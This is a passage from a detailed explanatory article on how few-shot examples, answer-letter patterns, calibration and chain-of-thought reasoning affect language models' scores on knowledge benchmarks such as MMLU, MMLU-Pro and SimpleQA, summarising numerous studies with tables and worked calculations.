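- Showing only the questions, or only the answers, was about as bad as having no examples, or worse. The models apparently needed to see that a question is followed by an answer.

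Increasing the number of examples beyond eight made little difference. Min and colleagues conclude that the models mostly already had the ability to do these tasks, and that the examples helped them apply it.

There are exceptions to Min and colleagues' averages. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points, and Kim and colleagues later found that systematically reversing labels substantially harms classification. Min and colleagues also didn't test free-response questions, so their result is more relevant to GPT-3's improvement on MMLU than to its larger improvement on WebQuestions.

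### Copying answers from the examples

Examples can also push a model towards particular answers. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four film reviews with the labels "Positive" or "Negative" and asked it to label another. Changing only the order of the four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

They traced much of this to two tendencies. The model favoured the label that appeared most often in the examples (majority label bias) and the labels near the end (recency bias). When the two conflicted, recency bias could be stronger. Given three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

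A model can repeat answers from the examples in its prompt, even when they are wrong for the question. Zhao and colleagues used LAMA, in which the model completes statements such as "Obama was born in". Given four examples, a 2.7-billion-parameter model repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, though one of those answers was correct for only 24.7% of the questions. At least a quarter of its responses were therefore wrong answers copied from the prompt.

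Despite the copying, examples greatly improved the scores on LAMA. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 23.5% with no examples, 48.9% with one, 62.0% with four and 63.8% with eight. Lucky copying can't account for all of this gain. Even if the model correctly answered every question whose answer appeared in its four examples, about 37 of its 62 points would still have come from other questions, which is more than its whole zero-shot score.

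More likely, the examples showed which kind of answer the tester wanted. "Obama was born in" could continue with "1961" or "Hawaii", and even for a model that has learned both, the prompt doesn't indicate which one will be marked correct. An example that ends in a place shows that the answer should be a place.

### Calibration with an empty question

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction for these biases, called contextual calibration. The tester keeps the examples but replaces the test question with something meaningless, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then give every label the same probability, so any difference is an estimate of the bias from the model and this particular prompt.

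If $\hat{p}$ is the list of label probabilities for a real question and $\hat{p}_{\text{cf}}$ is the list for the meaningless one, the corrected scores are

$$\hat{q} = W\hat{p}, \qquad W = \mathrm{diag}(\hat{p}_{\text{cf}})^{-1}$$

This just divides each label's probability by its probability for the meaningless question. The label with the highest result is the answer.

With one prompt containing two film reviews, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, and hence 38.2% of being negative. Suppose it then gives a real review 58% for positive and 42% for negative (these two numbers are invented). Without calibration, the answer is positive. With calibration, the scores are

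$$\frac{0.58}{0.618} \approx 0.94 \quad \text{(positive)}, \qquad \frac{0.42}{0.382} \approx 1.10 \quad \text{(negative)}$$

and the answer becomes negative. In effect, the model must now give "positive" more than 61.8% before it counts as the answer. A tester could do the same with the letters A to D, as long as the model's developer makes the probabilities available.

Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points in the experiments. On LAMA, GPT-3 tended to give common answers such as "America" when it had no examples, and calibration raised the large model's score from 23.5% to 30.1%. Four examples without calibration raised it to 62.0%, and adding calibration to those made no real difference (61.8%). So correcting the bias towards common answers produced less than a fifth of the improvement that the examples did.

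Calibration depends on a good estimate of the bias, which "N/A" may not give. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later variant that uses random words from the task's texts instead of "N/A". It also cites a finding that both versions can fail on tasks with several sentences of input when they estimate the bias inaccurately.

### Correct examples that do harm

Correct examples can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, even though wrong answers in the examples often do little damage. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited 32 labelled film reviews to reverse their opinions and updated the labels to match. One edited review reads "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", with the label "negative". Every example was still correct, but when all 32 were edited, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary reviews dropped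 from 98.2% to 66.0%.

When Qiu and colleagues replaced reviews with irrelevant facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, accuracy fell only slightly, so the models hadn't simply lost track of the task. They suggest that a model can take the reversal as part of the rule. After dozens of reviews in which a word like "wonderful" goes with "negative", it may also give that label to a review that really is positive.

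Larger models were less affected, and the edited reviews made little difference to the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models. The experiments covered sentiment, logic and mathematics, so they don't show how much unsuitable examples would hurt factual recall. MMLU's examples come from the same subjects as its test questions, which should reduce this risk.

### Questions made of random words

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, made a test called NonsenseQA on which knowledge can't help. It has 1,000 questions with four options each, all made of random words. One option per question is randomly chosen as "correct", so a model should get 25%.

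In one experiment, 13 open models were given a 5-shot prompt and told to think step by step. The correct options were moved so that all five examples and every test question had the same answer letter, such as B. gpt-oss-20b (95.4%) and Nemotron-Cascade-8B (95.2%) had the highest averages, and no model averaged below 40%. The written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b referred explicitly to the answers to the earlier questions. Qwen3-8B's reasoning didn't, but the model still averaged 66.7%.

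This experiment is a stress test, since ordinary benchmarks don't put every correct answer in the same place. A person might well spot the pattern too. When the answers weren't moved, all the models scored around 25%, according to the paper's text. The paper's detailed results list much higher scores for this condition, but the text is probably right, because a random and evenly spread answer key has no pattern to predict. The experiment shows that models can exploit a pattern in the examples, but it doesn't measure how much such patterns inflate published scores.

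The effect can also be large on real questions. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Nemotron-3-Nano scored 63.9% with the correct answers in their original positions. When Nowak and colleagues moved the correct answers to the same position in every example and test question, it scored up to 94.4%.

Their remedy is to replace the letter in front of each option with a dash and have the model write out the option it chooses. A small text-similarity model then matches the response to the options. With this method, Nemotron-3-Nano's CommonsenseQA scores stayed between 72.7% and 75.2% wherever the correct answer appeared among the options. The remedy is incomplete, as gpt-oss-20b still averaged 54% on the nonsense questions.

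### Which models still need examples?

Instruction-tuned models should need examples less than GPT-3 did. Some early chat models did worse with them. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding* (2023), five examples lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's scores in four school subjects and the small ChatGLM 6B's scores in all of them. In an unfinished report on evaluating language models, Somani (2024) recommended testing large frontier models with no examples, or two at most, but found that smaller models still benefited from more.

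In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) tested 20 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, first with no examples and then with three. They labelled the answer options with letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and counted a response as correct only if it was exactly the right label. On average, the examples raised accuracy by 3.1 points with letters and 3.3 with Roman numerals, and lowered it by 0.2 with numbers, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

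The averages conceal some very large changes, which are informative because Lim and Lim also recorded how often each model produced a valid label. Here are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in per cent:

| Option labels | Valid answers, no examples | Valid answers, three examples | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 15.0 | 79.1 | 8.4 | 34.9 |
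| Numbers | 99.8 | 99.7 | 39.4 | 25.8 |

With letters, examples quadrupled the model's accuracy. But the number of valid answers grew even more, so the share of them that were right fell from about 56% to 44%. The few questions the model answered validly without examples may have been easier. With numbers, almost every answer was already valid without examples, so there was no format problem to fix, and adding examples lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. Lim and Lim don't explain the drop, but the copying that Zhao and colleagues found is one possible cause.

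Models that already followed the format changed much less. The 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and OLMo 2 answered with a valid letter at least 94% of the time without examples, and three examples changed their accuracy by less than a percentage point. However, Lim and Lim ran compressed versions of all the models, and tested the largest on only 5% of the questions.

Newer models also seem to benefit less from examples, at least in logic. Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy on the hardest questions in the ProverQA test, first without examples and then with eight examples with worked reasoning. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 58.3% to 75.0%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 59.3% to 75.2%. Among the newer models, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 82.0% to 87.1%, while Gemma-4-31B fell from 87.3% to 85.9%. Worked examples can teach a method for solving logic puzzles, so these improvements are probably larger than plain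 question-and-answer pairs would produce on a test of facts.

These results suggest that examples are still worth using for base models, and for instruction-tuned models that often get the answer format wrong. Testers can probably leave them out for a large recent model that follows the format without help. None of these comparisons looks at reasoning models separately on factual questions, but such a model can presumably work out the format from an instruction. If testers do include examples, the behaviour of gpt-oss-20b is a reason to balance the answer letters.

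### Does a gain from examples show knowledge or format?

Suppose that a model scores 15% without examples and 30% with them. The extra 15 points arguably reflect knowledge the model already had, because the examples rarely contain the answers and the weights haven't changed. GPT-3's 6-point gain on MMLU partly supports this reading. Comparing letter probabilities gives every question a valid answer even without examples, so the gain can't have come from fixing unreadable responses.

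However, GPT-3 may have become better at matching its answers to letters, which is also a matter of format. Llama's results are stronger evidence that the examples help with format. Three examples added 26.5 points when the options had letters, but Llama had already scored higher with numbered options and no examples. The same three examples can hardly have given it knowledge when the options had letters and removed it when they had numbers.

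The higher of the zero-shot and few-shot scores is usually the better estimate of a model's factual knowledge, provided that the examples don't give away the answers or a pattern in the answer key. The difference between the scores mostly measures how badly the zero-shot prompt worked for that model. A model that gains 15 points from examples doesn't necessarily have more knowledge than one that gains none. It may only have been worse at inferring from the zero-shot prompt what kind of answer was expected. Reporting the share of valid answers next to each score, as Lim and Lim did, makes it much easier to tell whether this explains the gain.

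## How much does step-by-step reasoning raise scores on knowledge tests?

Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models in 2024 and found that letting a model reason in writing raised its MMLU score by about 3 points on average and its MMLU-Pro score by about 10. Developers use both tests to measure knowledge, but most of the extra points seem to come from questions that need calculation, not from better recall of facts. On questions that mainly ask for a fact, models of that generation gained little on average, and some scored lower.

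### Where chain of thought helps

Sprague and colleagues first searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning with direct answers on the same model and dataset, which gave them 1,218 comparisons. CoT added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. For all other tasks together, the average score was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without. These included "encyclopedic knowledge" tasks, but the model usually had a text to consult in them, so the result is weak evidence about whether CoT helps models recall facts from their weights.

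They then ran their own tests of 14 instruction-tuned models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets. These are the average accuracies with zero-shot prompts, in per cent:

| Kind of task | Direct answer | CoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |
| Soft reasoning (inference in ordinary language) | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
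| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |

The knowledge row averages four very different results: gains of 0.8 points on ARC Easy, 2.5 on ARC Challenge, 3.2 on MMLU and 10.3 on MMLU-Pro. Some of this has nothing to do with reasoning. GPT-4o mini rose from 82.6% to 93.3% on ARC Challenge, but the scoring software couldn't find an answer in 10.0% of its direct responses, while it found one in every CoT response. (The mathematical row includes GPQA, where every model scored between 18% and 28% in both settings. Guessing gives 25%, so this run can't show whether reasoning helps on GPQA.)

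### The equals sign as a marker

MMLU contains both algebra and world history, so Sprague and colleagues looked for a rule to predict which questions benefit from CoT. They trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and in the models' responses, but found that checking for an equals sign worked just as well. CoT was likely to help if "=" appeared in either the question or the model's written reasoning.

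About a tenth of MMLU questions met this condition. For GPT-4o it was 10.3%, and these questions supplied 2.4 of the 4.2 points that the model gained from CoT. One can work out how much accuracy rose within each group:

$$\frac{2.4}{0.103} \approx 23 \text{ points with “=”}, \qquad \frac{1.8}{0.897} \approx 2 \text{ points without}$$

The paper's best-known figure is that "as much as 95%" of the gain on MMLU comes from questions with an equals sign, which is near the top of a very wide range. The share was 9.8% for Llama 2 7B, 57.6% for GPT-4o, 94.0% for Llama 3.1 70B and 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. Llama 3.1 70B gained only 1.9 points in total, so a few different answers could change its share a lot.

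A more basic weakness of the marker is that the equals sign may appear only in the model's response. This means nobody can sort the questions before running the model, and the same question can count as mathematical for one model but not for another. The sign also shows only that somebody wrote an equation, so it misses reasoning in words.

StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting raised scores on it by 4.3 points on average, and the improvement was statistically significant for 10 of the 14 models. So CoT can help a model combine facts even when no arithmetic is involved, although GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the group, did slightly worse with it.

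### Splitting MMLU by subject

A split that doesn't depend on any model's output would avoid the post-hoc problem. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, sorted MMLU's 57 subjects in advance, mainly by whether their questions contain equals signs. This gave 18 "symbolic reasoning" subjects, such as physics and accounting, and 39 "knowledge recall" subjects, such as geography and virology. They then tested three models with zero-shot prompts. The gains from CoT, in percentage points:

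| Model | All subjects | Reasoning subjects | Knowledge subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +4.60 | +14.93 | +1.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | +6.63 | +17.65 | +3.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.24 | +5.65 | −1.36 |

The overall gain is a weighted average of the other two, so GPT-4o's row shows how many of the questions belong to reasoning subjects. If their share is $r$, then

$$14.93\,r + 1.56\,(1 - r) = 4.60, \qquad r = \frac{4.60 - 1.56}{14.93 - 1.56} \approx 0.23$$

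These subjects contribute $0.23 \times 14.93 \approx 3.4$ of the 4.60 points. In other words, about 23% of the questions produce about three quarters of the gain. (Hoshino and colleagues describe their split as roughly 2:1 in favour of knowledge, which fits the number of subjects but not the number of questions.)

Even the 1.56-point gain on knowledge subjects probably overstates how much CoT helped GPT-4o with recall. The knowledge group includes High School Statistics, which involves calculation and where the model gained 12.50 points, and Moral Scenarios, where it gained 14.30. Each Moral Scenarios question presents two short stories, and each option gives a verdict on both, so Sprague and colleagues had already described it as a symbolic combination of two simpler questions.

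Statistics and Moral Scenarios have 216 and 895 test questions, so their gains amount to about 27 and 128 extra correct answers. The knowledge group has 10,841 questions, so its gain of 1.56 points is about 169 extra correct answers. The other 37 subjects account for about 14 of these, which is a gain of 0.14 points on their questions. If statistics and Moral Scenarios were counted as reasoning subjects, reasoning subjects would account for about 98% of GPT-4o's overall gain instead of 74%.

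Moving subjects is a post-hoc choice, although in both cases there is a reason for it that doesn't depend on the scores. There is also some evidence for a small benefit elsewhere. Hoshino and colleagues also found that CoT raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 1.69 points, from 75.07% to 76.76%, on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with almost no equations. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gain was 37.30 points.

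### Voting over several chains of thought

Hoshino and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether self-consistency helps with recall. In this method, the tester samples several chains of thought for the same question and takes the most common final answer. For example, if a model is asked for the height of Mount Fuji, and two of its three chains end in 3,776 metres while the third ends in Everest's height, the method gives the right answer.

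Using more reasoning chains per question raised GPT-4o's score on the knowledge subjects from 87.12% with one chain to 87.85% with five and 88.04% with twenty. Five chains cost roughly five times as much as one and added 0.73 points, or about 80 more correct answers. Another fifteen chains added only 0.19 points.

Voting across several reasoning chains can matter even for a question that takes a single step. Hoshino and colleagues looked at individual responses and found that the model wrote different, equally plausible justifications for different options. For a question about when planners carry out a situation analysis, the model placed it in the stage of defining the programme in one chain and in the stage of planning the programme in another. On knowledge subjects, agreement among the chains also correlated moderately with correctness (0.40 for five chains and 0.42 for twenty).

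However, the experiment compares a vote over several chains with a single chain, not with a vote over several direct answers, so it can't separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of asking repeatedly. On the knowledge subjects, Qwen2.5-32B scored 80.65% when it answered each question directly once, 79.81% with a vote over five chains, and 81.65% with a vote over twenty.

### Why reasoning helps more on MMLU-Pro

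MMLU-Pro rewards CoT far more than MMLU does. Wang and colleagues compared the two tests when they introduced MMLU-Pro:

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, CoT | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| Phi-3 medium | 78.0 | 79.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 66.6 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 7B (base) | 66.0 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 33.7 |

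Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro. It lowered the scores of the two small base models by almost 4 points on MMLU but raised them on MMLU-Pro.

MMLU-Pro's questions differ from MMLU's in three ways. First, Wang and colleagues filtered out easy MMLU questions, which removed a much larger share of the factual questions (57% in history and 55% in psychology) than of the mathematical ones (16%). Second, they added science and engineering problems, many of which require a long calculation. About 93% of the engineering questions come from a website of worked problems, while history, law and philosophy contain only old MMLU questions. Third, they added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, so a model with partial knowledge of the answer has more options to rule out, and a guess among the ten options is right 10% of the time instead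 of 25%.

The equals sign is an imperfect marker, but it allows a rough estimate of how much the mix of questions matters. For GPT-4o, it marked 10.3% of MMLU and 44.1% of MMLU-Pro. In the analysis by Sprague and colleagues, the marked questions accounted for 17.1 of the 17.7 points that GPT-4o gained on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy there rose by about 39 points on marked questions and about 1 point on unmarked ones. On MMLU, accuracy on marked questions rose by 23 points. If MMLU had the same share of marked questions as MMLU-Pro, and accuracy on them still rose by 23 points, they would have added about 10 points to the overall score. The mix of questions therefore explains roughly half of the difference between the gains on the two tests. The rest comes from a larger benefit per marked question, presumably because the calculations in MMLU-Pro are longer.

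A chain-of-thought score on MMLU-Pro is a poor measure of knowledge alone. Wang and colleagues had experts examine 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. They attributed 35% to a lack of specialist knowledge, 39% to faulty reasoning and 12% to miscalculation. In the cases of faulty reasoning, the model often had the right facts.

### Comparing scores from different settings

The size of the CoT gain also depends on how accurate the direct answers are. Three teams tested GPT-4o on MMLU with and without CoT. Its score rose from 87.2% to 88.7% with CoT in tests by Wang and colleagues, from 83.4% to 87.5% in tests by Sprague and colleagues, and from 83.3% to 87.9% in tests by Hoshino and colleagues. The gain varied from 1.5 to 4.6 points almost entirely because the direct scores differed.

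Solved examples may explain part of this, since the two lower baselines come from zero-shot prompts. Sprague and colleagues tested ten of their models with and without examples. Adding them reduced the average gain from CoT on MMLU from 3.3 to 2.5 points, mostly because direct answers improved. Qwen 2 72B rose from 77.8% to 81.8% when it answered directly, but only from 81.3% to 82.7% with CoT.

A well-known case of mismatched settings dates from December 2023, when Google announced its Gemini models. Google's *Introducing Gemini* described Gemini Ultra as the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, with 90.0%. A Google web page set this score next to 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, with a footnote about "different prompting techniques". The GPT-4 score was 5-shot, while Gemini Ultra's came from 32 chains of thought per question. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives both models'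 scores in both settings:

| Setting | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 32 chains of thought | 90.0 | 87.3 |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in the 5-shot setting, and Gemini Ultra leads by about the same margin with 32 reasoning chains. The web page gave Gemini Ultra a 3.6-point lead. The claim about human experts, whose score was estimated at 89.8%, also depends on the setting.

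The 32-chain method used the chains' most common answer if enough of them agreed, and the model's direct answer otherwise. Google chose the agreement threshold on a separate set of questions. According to the report's appendix, Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% with direct answers, 85.0% with 32 chains and no fallback, and 90.0% with the fallback. The fallback therefore accounted for five of the six points gained over direct answers. To add five points, it must have replaced a wrong vote with a correct direct answer on at least 5% of all questions.

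*An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent study that gave every model the same prompts, reports that chain-of-thought prompting lowered the MMLU scores of three of the four models tested.

Some comparisons still change both the examples and the reasoning, so they don't isolate the effect of either. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), for example, compares Apple's 5-shot setting for MMLU with zero-shot CoT and finds that Apple's model does significantly better with CoT.

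### What model reports state in 2026

Developers often test a base model and the released model built from it under different settings. DeepSeek's model card for DeepSeek-V4 gives 5-shot scores for the base models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The table lists the number of examples but not whether the models could reason in writing. NVIDIA's page on DeepSeek-V4-Pro lists scores for the released models by reasoning mode (Non-Think, High and Max). The difference between a base score and a released score may therefore reflect the change of setting as well as the effect of further training.

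*MobileMoE* (2026), a report on small models for phones and similar devices, avoids this by using five examples on MMLU for both base and instruction-tuned models and turning thinking off for the instruction-tuned ones. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) has the clearest labels. It lists the prompt for each test (5-shot for MMLU, 5-shot CoT for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond) and separately gives the model's response mode, either direct response or Think.

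Those labels need to be separate because a model with thinking turned off can still reason in its visible answer, so a "5-shot", "non-thinking" test isn't necessarily a no-CoT test. *ShopX* (2026), which describes a shopping model, reports 5-shot MMLU-Pro results with thinking disabled but allows up to 2,048 tokens per response, which is plenty for a chain of thought. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) explicitly prompts for reasoning on MMLU-Pro, with worked examples and an instruction to think step by step, and sets a limit of 8,192 tokens.

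The problems with extracting answers from text affect reasoning models too. On MMLU-Pro, *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports higher scores when the model generates its final answer again after its reasoning than when the usual search patterns extract the answer from its output.

These reports cover open models and small ones, and they don't establish how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google test their current models.

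### What a small average gain can hide

If CoT changes a model's answer from wrong to right on a share $g$ of all questions, and from right to wrong on a share $l$, the score changes by $g - l$. GPT-4o's 1.56-point gain on knowledge subjects could mean that CoT corrected its answers to 1.56% of the questions and made none wrong. It could equally mean that CoT corrected 8% and made 6.44% wrong, in which case reasoning had a large effect on recall in both directions.

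Gemini Ultra's fallback result suggests that such losses can be substantial. For GPT-4o, losses in some subjects also offset part of the gains in others. CoT lowered its accuracy in 17 of MMLU's 57 subjects, including Global Facts (by 5.00 points), High School World History (4.22) and Philosophy (3.86). Excluding statistics and Moral Scenarios, the model answered about 79 more questions correctly in some knowledge subjects and about 65 fewer in others. Many of these subjects are small, and the drop in Global Facts is only five questions, so a second run might show losses in different subjects. Gains and losses also cancel within subjects, but these totals can't show that.

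Meincke and colleagues ran GPQA Diamond 25 times and also measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly every time. For Gemini Pro 1.5, CoT raised the average accuracy but lowered this share by 17.2 percentage points. The model seems to have made occasional mistakes on questions that it had reliably answered without reasoning. GPQA Diamond isn't a test of pure recall, but the same thing could happen on one.

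MMLU scores also have limited room to improve. GPT-4o already answered 85.56% of the knowledge questions correctly without step-by-step reasoning, and Hoshino and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 9% of MMLU's questions contain errors. A model that recalled every fact would still lose points on some of those. A small gain on MMLU therefore doesn't rule out a larger one on harder factual questions.

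Most of this evidence also comes from models that had no training in long reasoning. When Sprague and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step on MMLU, it wrote an average of 461 characters before its answer, about one short paragraph. Current reasoning models can write far more. Meincke and colleagues found small changes for reasoning models, but those models reasoned regardless of the prompt, so the results don't show how much reasoning itself helps. A better test would compare the same model with thinking on and off, using questions that require only a single fact. Free-response questions would be preferable, because reasoning can help more on them than these MMLU results suggest.

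## Why can reasoning help a model recall a single fact?

In 2026, several teams found that written reasoning helps models recall single facts, such as who wrote a certain novel, even though questions about them have no steps to work through. The gain was more than ten points in some cases. Reasoning seems to help mainly because it gives the model more computation before it answers, and because the model often writes down related facts that make the right answer more likely.

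### The same model with reasoning on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models that let the user switch reasoning on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Both modes use the same weights, so the stored facts are the same too. The team asked the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from templates. They used four templates, with 250 questions each: which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book and who somebody is married to. The answers to these are unambiguous and hard to guess. (For a question about somebody's profession, a model could just name a common one.)

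They sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode and computed pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model gives $n$ answers to a question and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. If a model answers a question 10 times and is right twice, pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 0.2, and pass@5 is $1 - 56/252 \approx 0.78$. A test's score is the average over its questions.

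Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both tests, often by more at high $k$ than at $k = 1$. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the score at some values of $k$.

The gap at high $k$ is more surprising, because it means reasoning must also produce answers that the model almost never gives directly. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time without reasoning, it will almost certainly give it at least once in 100 attempts ($1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.99$). Turning such 5% answers into 60% answers would raise accuracy, but if reasoning did only that, the two pass@k curves would meet well before $k = 100$. An answer with a probability of 0.1%, by contrast, has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 attempts. The models had no access to search, so the additional answers presumably came from facts in the weights that direct questions didn't retrieve.

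Lucky guesses are another possible source. Some SimpleQA questions ask for a year, and a model that varies its guesses will eventually hit the right one. This can't explain much of the result on EntityQuestions, where the answers are names. The measured effect of reasoning may also be too small because, according to *Thinking Inertia* (2026), models often write some visible reasoning even with thinking switched off, and do so more on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones.

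### Simple and complex questions

Perhaps the gains come from a minority of questions that need several steps. Gekhman and colleagues counted a question in SimpleQA Verified as complex if the dataset labels it as multi-step or as requiring reasoning. About 90% of the questions are single-step.

To compare the two groups, they summarised each pass@k curve in one number. If $r_k$ is the relative gain in pass@k from reasoning, then

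$$\Omega(N) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k\, r_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k}$$

This is an average that gives more weight to high $k$. With gains of 20% at $k = 1$ and 50% at $k = 2$, for instance, $\Omega(2)$ is $(20 + 2 \times 50)/3 = 40\%$.

Reasoning didn't help detectably more on complex questions than on simple ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it isn't clear that reasoning helped on the complex questions at all, because the 95% confidence interval includes zero. However, there are so few complex questions that the intervals are wide and could easily hide a moderate difference. The two groups also cover different facts, so a cleaner test would ask for the same fact in a simple and a complex form. Still, the complex questions can't account for most of the overall gain, because there are too few of them and their gain wasn't detectably larger.

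$\Omega$ was larger for the weaker models, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that these models have more knowledge they can't reach directly. This interpretation is less convincing, because a relative measure is larger for the same gain when the starting score is low. A rise from 10% to 15% counts as 50%, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%.

### Meaningless text in place of reasoning

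A model runs every token of its input through the same stack of layers, and each layer can use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. A longer input therefore lets the model do more computation before it answers, even if the extra tokens are meaningless ones, called filler tokens.

To test whether this extra computation helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

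The model might perform better in reasoning mode, whatever the reasoning contains, because its developers trained it more in that mode. To test this, the team also tried a version with just one "Let me think." The model did consistently worse with it than with the long version. Neither version contains any information, so the difference must come from the length.

Full reasoning gave 27.9% and 56.9% on the same questions, excluding 25 and 39 respectively for technical reasons. Filler alone therefore produced roughly three quarters of the gain in single-answer accuracy on SimpleQA Verified and a larger share on EntityQuestions. Filler scored below full reasoning on $\Omega$ at every length, so the content of the reasoning probably matters most for answers the model rarely reaches.

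Filler is also more limited in principle than real reasoning. When a model writes its own word, the result of a full pass through the layers becomes input to the next pass, so the model can build on it. Filler words are fixed in advance, so they let the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. Gekhman and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe filler as a way around the depth limit of a single pass.

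On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily up to 16,384. Real reasoning also seems to have a limit. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, with almost no change in accuracy. The Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6% on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, though, because the smaller budget often cut the reasoning off. These results compare longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, so some reasoning could still be clearly better than none.

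Studies of filler from 2022 and 2023 found no effect, and later studies found one only after training models specifically to use filler. Today's reasoning models may have learned to use it as a by-product of learning to reason at length.

### Recalling related facts

In its reasoning on these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly listed candidate answers, recalled facts about the topic or planned a web search that it couldn't carry out. It rarely derived an answer. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that reasoning helped partly because the recalled facts made the answer easier to retrieve, much as thinking of one word helps people think of related words. They call this factual priming.

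Their test had several steps:

1. Another model extracted the facts from the reasoning.
2. A filter removed facts that only repeated the question.
3. A second filter removed statements that gave away the answer, whether that was the correct answer or the one the model had settled on.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question again with reasoning off and the remaining facts in its prompt.

As a control, the team replaced the facts with a sentence stating that there was no factual information, repeated to the same length. The model did much better with the real facts than with this control on both tests, and the facts recovered most of the gain in pass@k from full reasoning. The model did better still when the team switched reasoning on and put the facts in place of its own reasoning. On EntityQuestions, this matched full reasoning with far fewer tokens.

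In one example, the model is asked who the tenth king of Nepal was. Without reasoning, it answers "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it lists the kings in order and correctly answers Birendra. When the filter removes the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, the model still gets the answer right from the other facts. With the meaningless control text, it names the seventh king. The example illustrates the method clearly, although counting through a list of kings is arguably a procedure with steps and not the recall of a single fact.

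The second filter kept statements that mentioned the answer without connecting it to the question, so the model may sometimes have picked the answer from the names in the list. When the team removed every mention of the answer, the facts helped less but still clearly beat the control, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on seeing the answer.

### When the recalled facts are wrong

A model that recalls supporting facts as it reasons can also invent them, and its final answer is then less likely to be correct. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check every fact in every reasoning text. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of the texts whose facts were all correct and in 26.4% of those with at least one error. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

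Much of this gap could arise because obscure topics lead to both invented facts and wrong answers. The team therefore also compared the two kinds of text within each question that had at least ten of each. The gap remained but looked much smaller. They fitted lines that predict a question's accuracy when the text contains invented facts from its accuracy when it doesn't. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean that a gain in one goes with an equal gain in the other. Even this comparison doesn't prove that the invented facts cause the wrong answers. A sampled text may confuse two people with the same name early on, for example, and both the invented fact and the wrong answer could follow from that.

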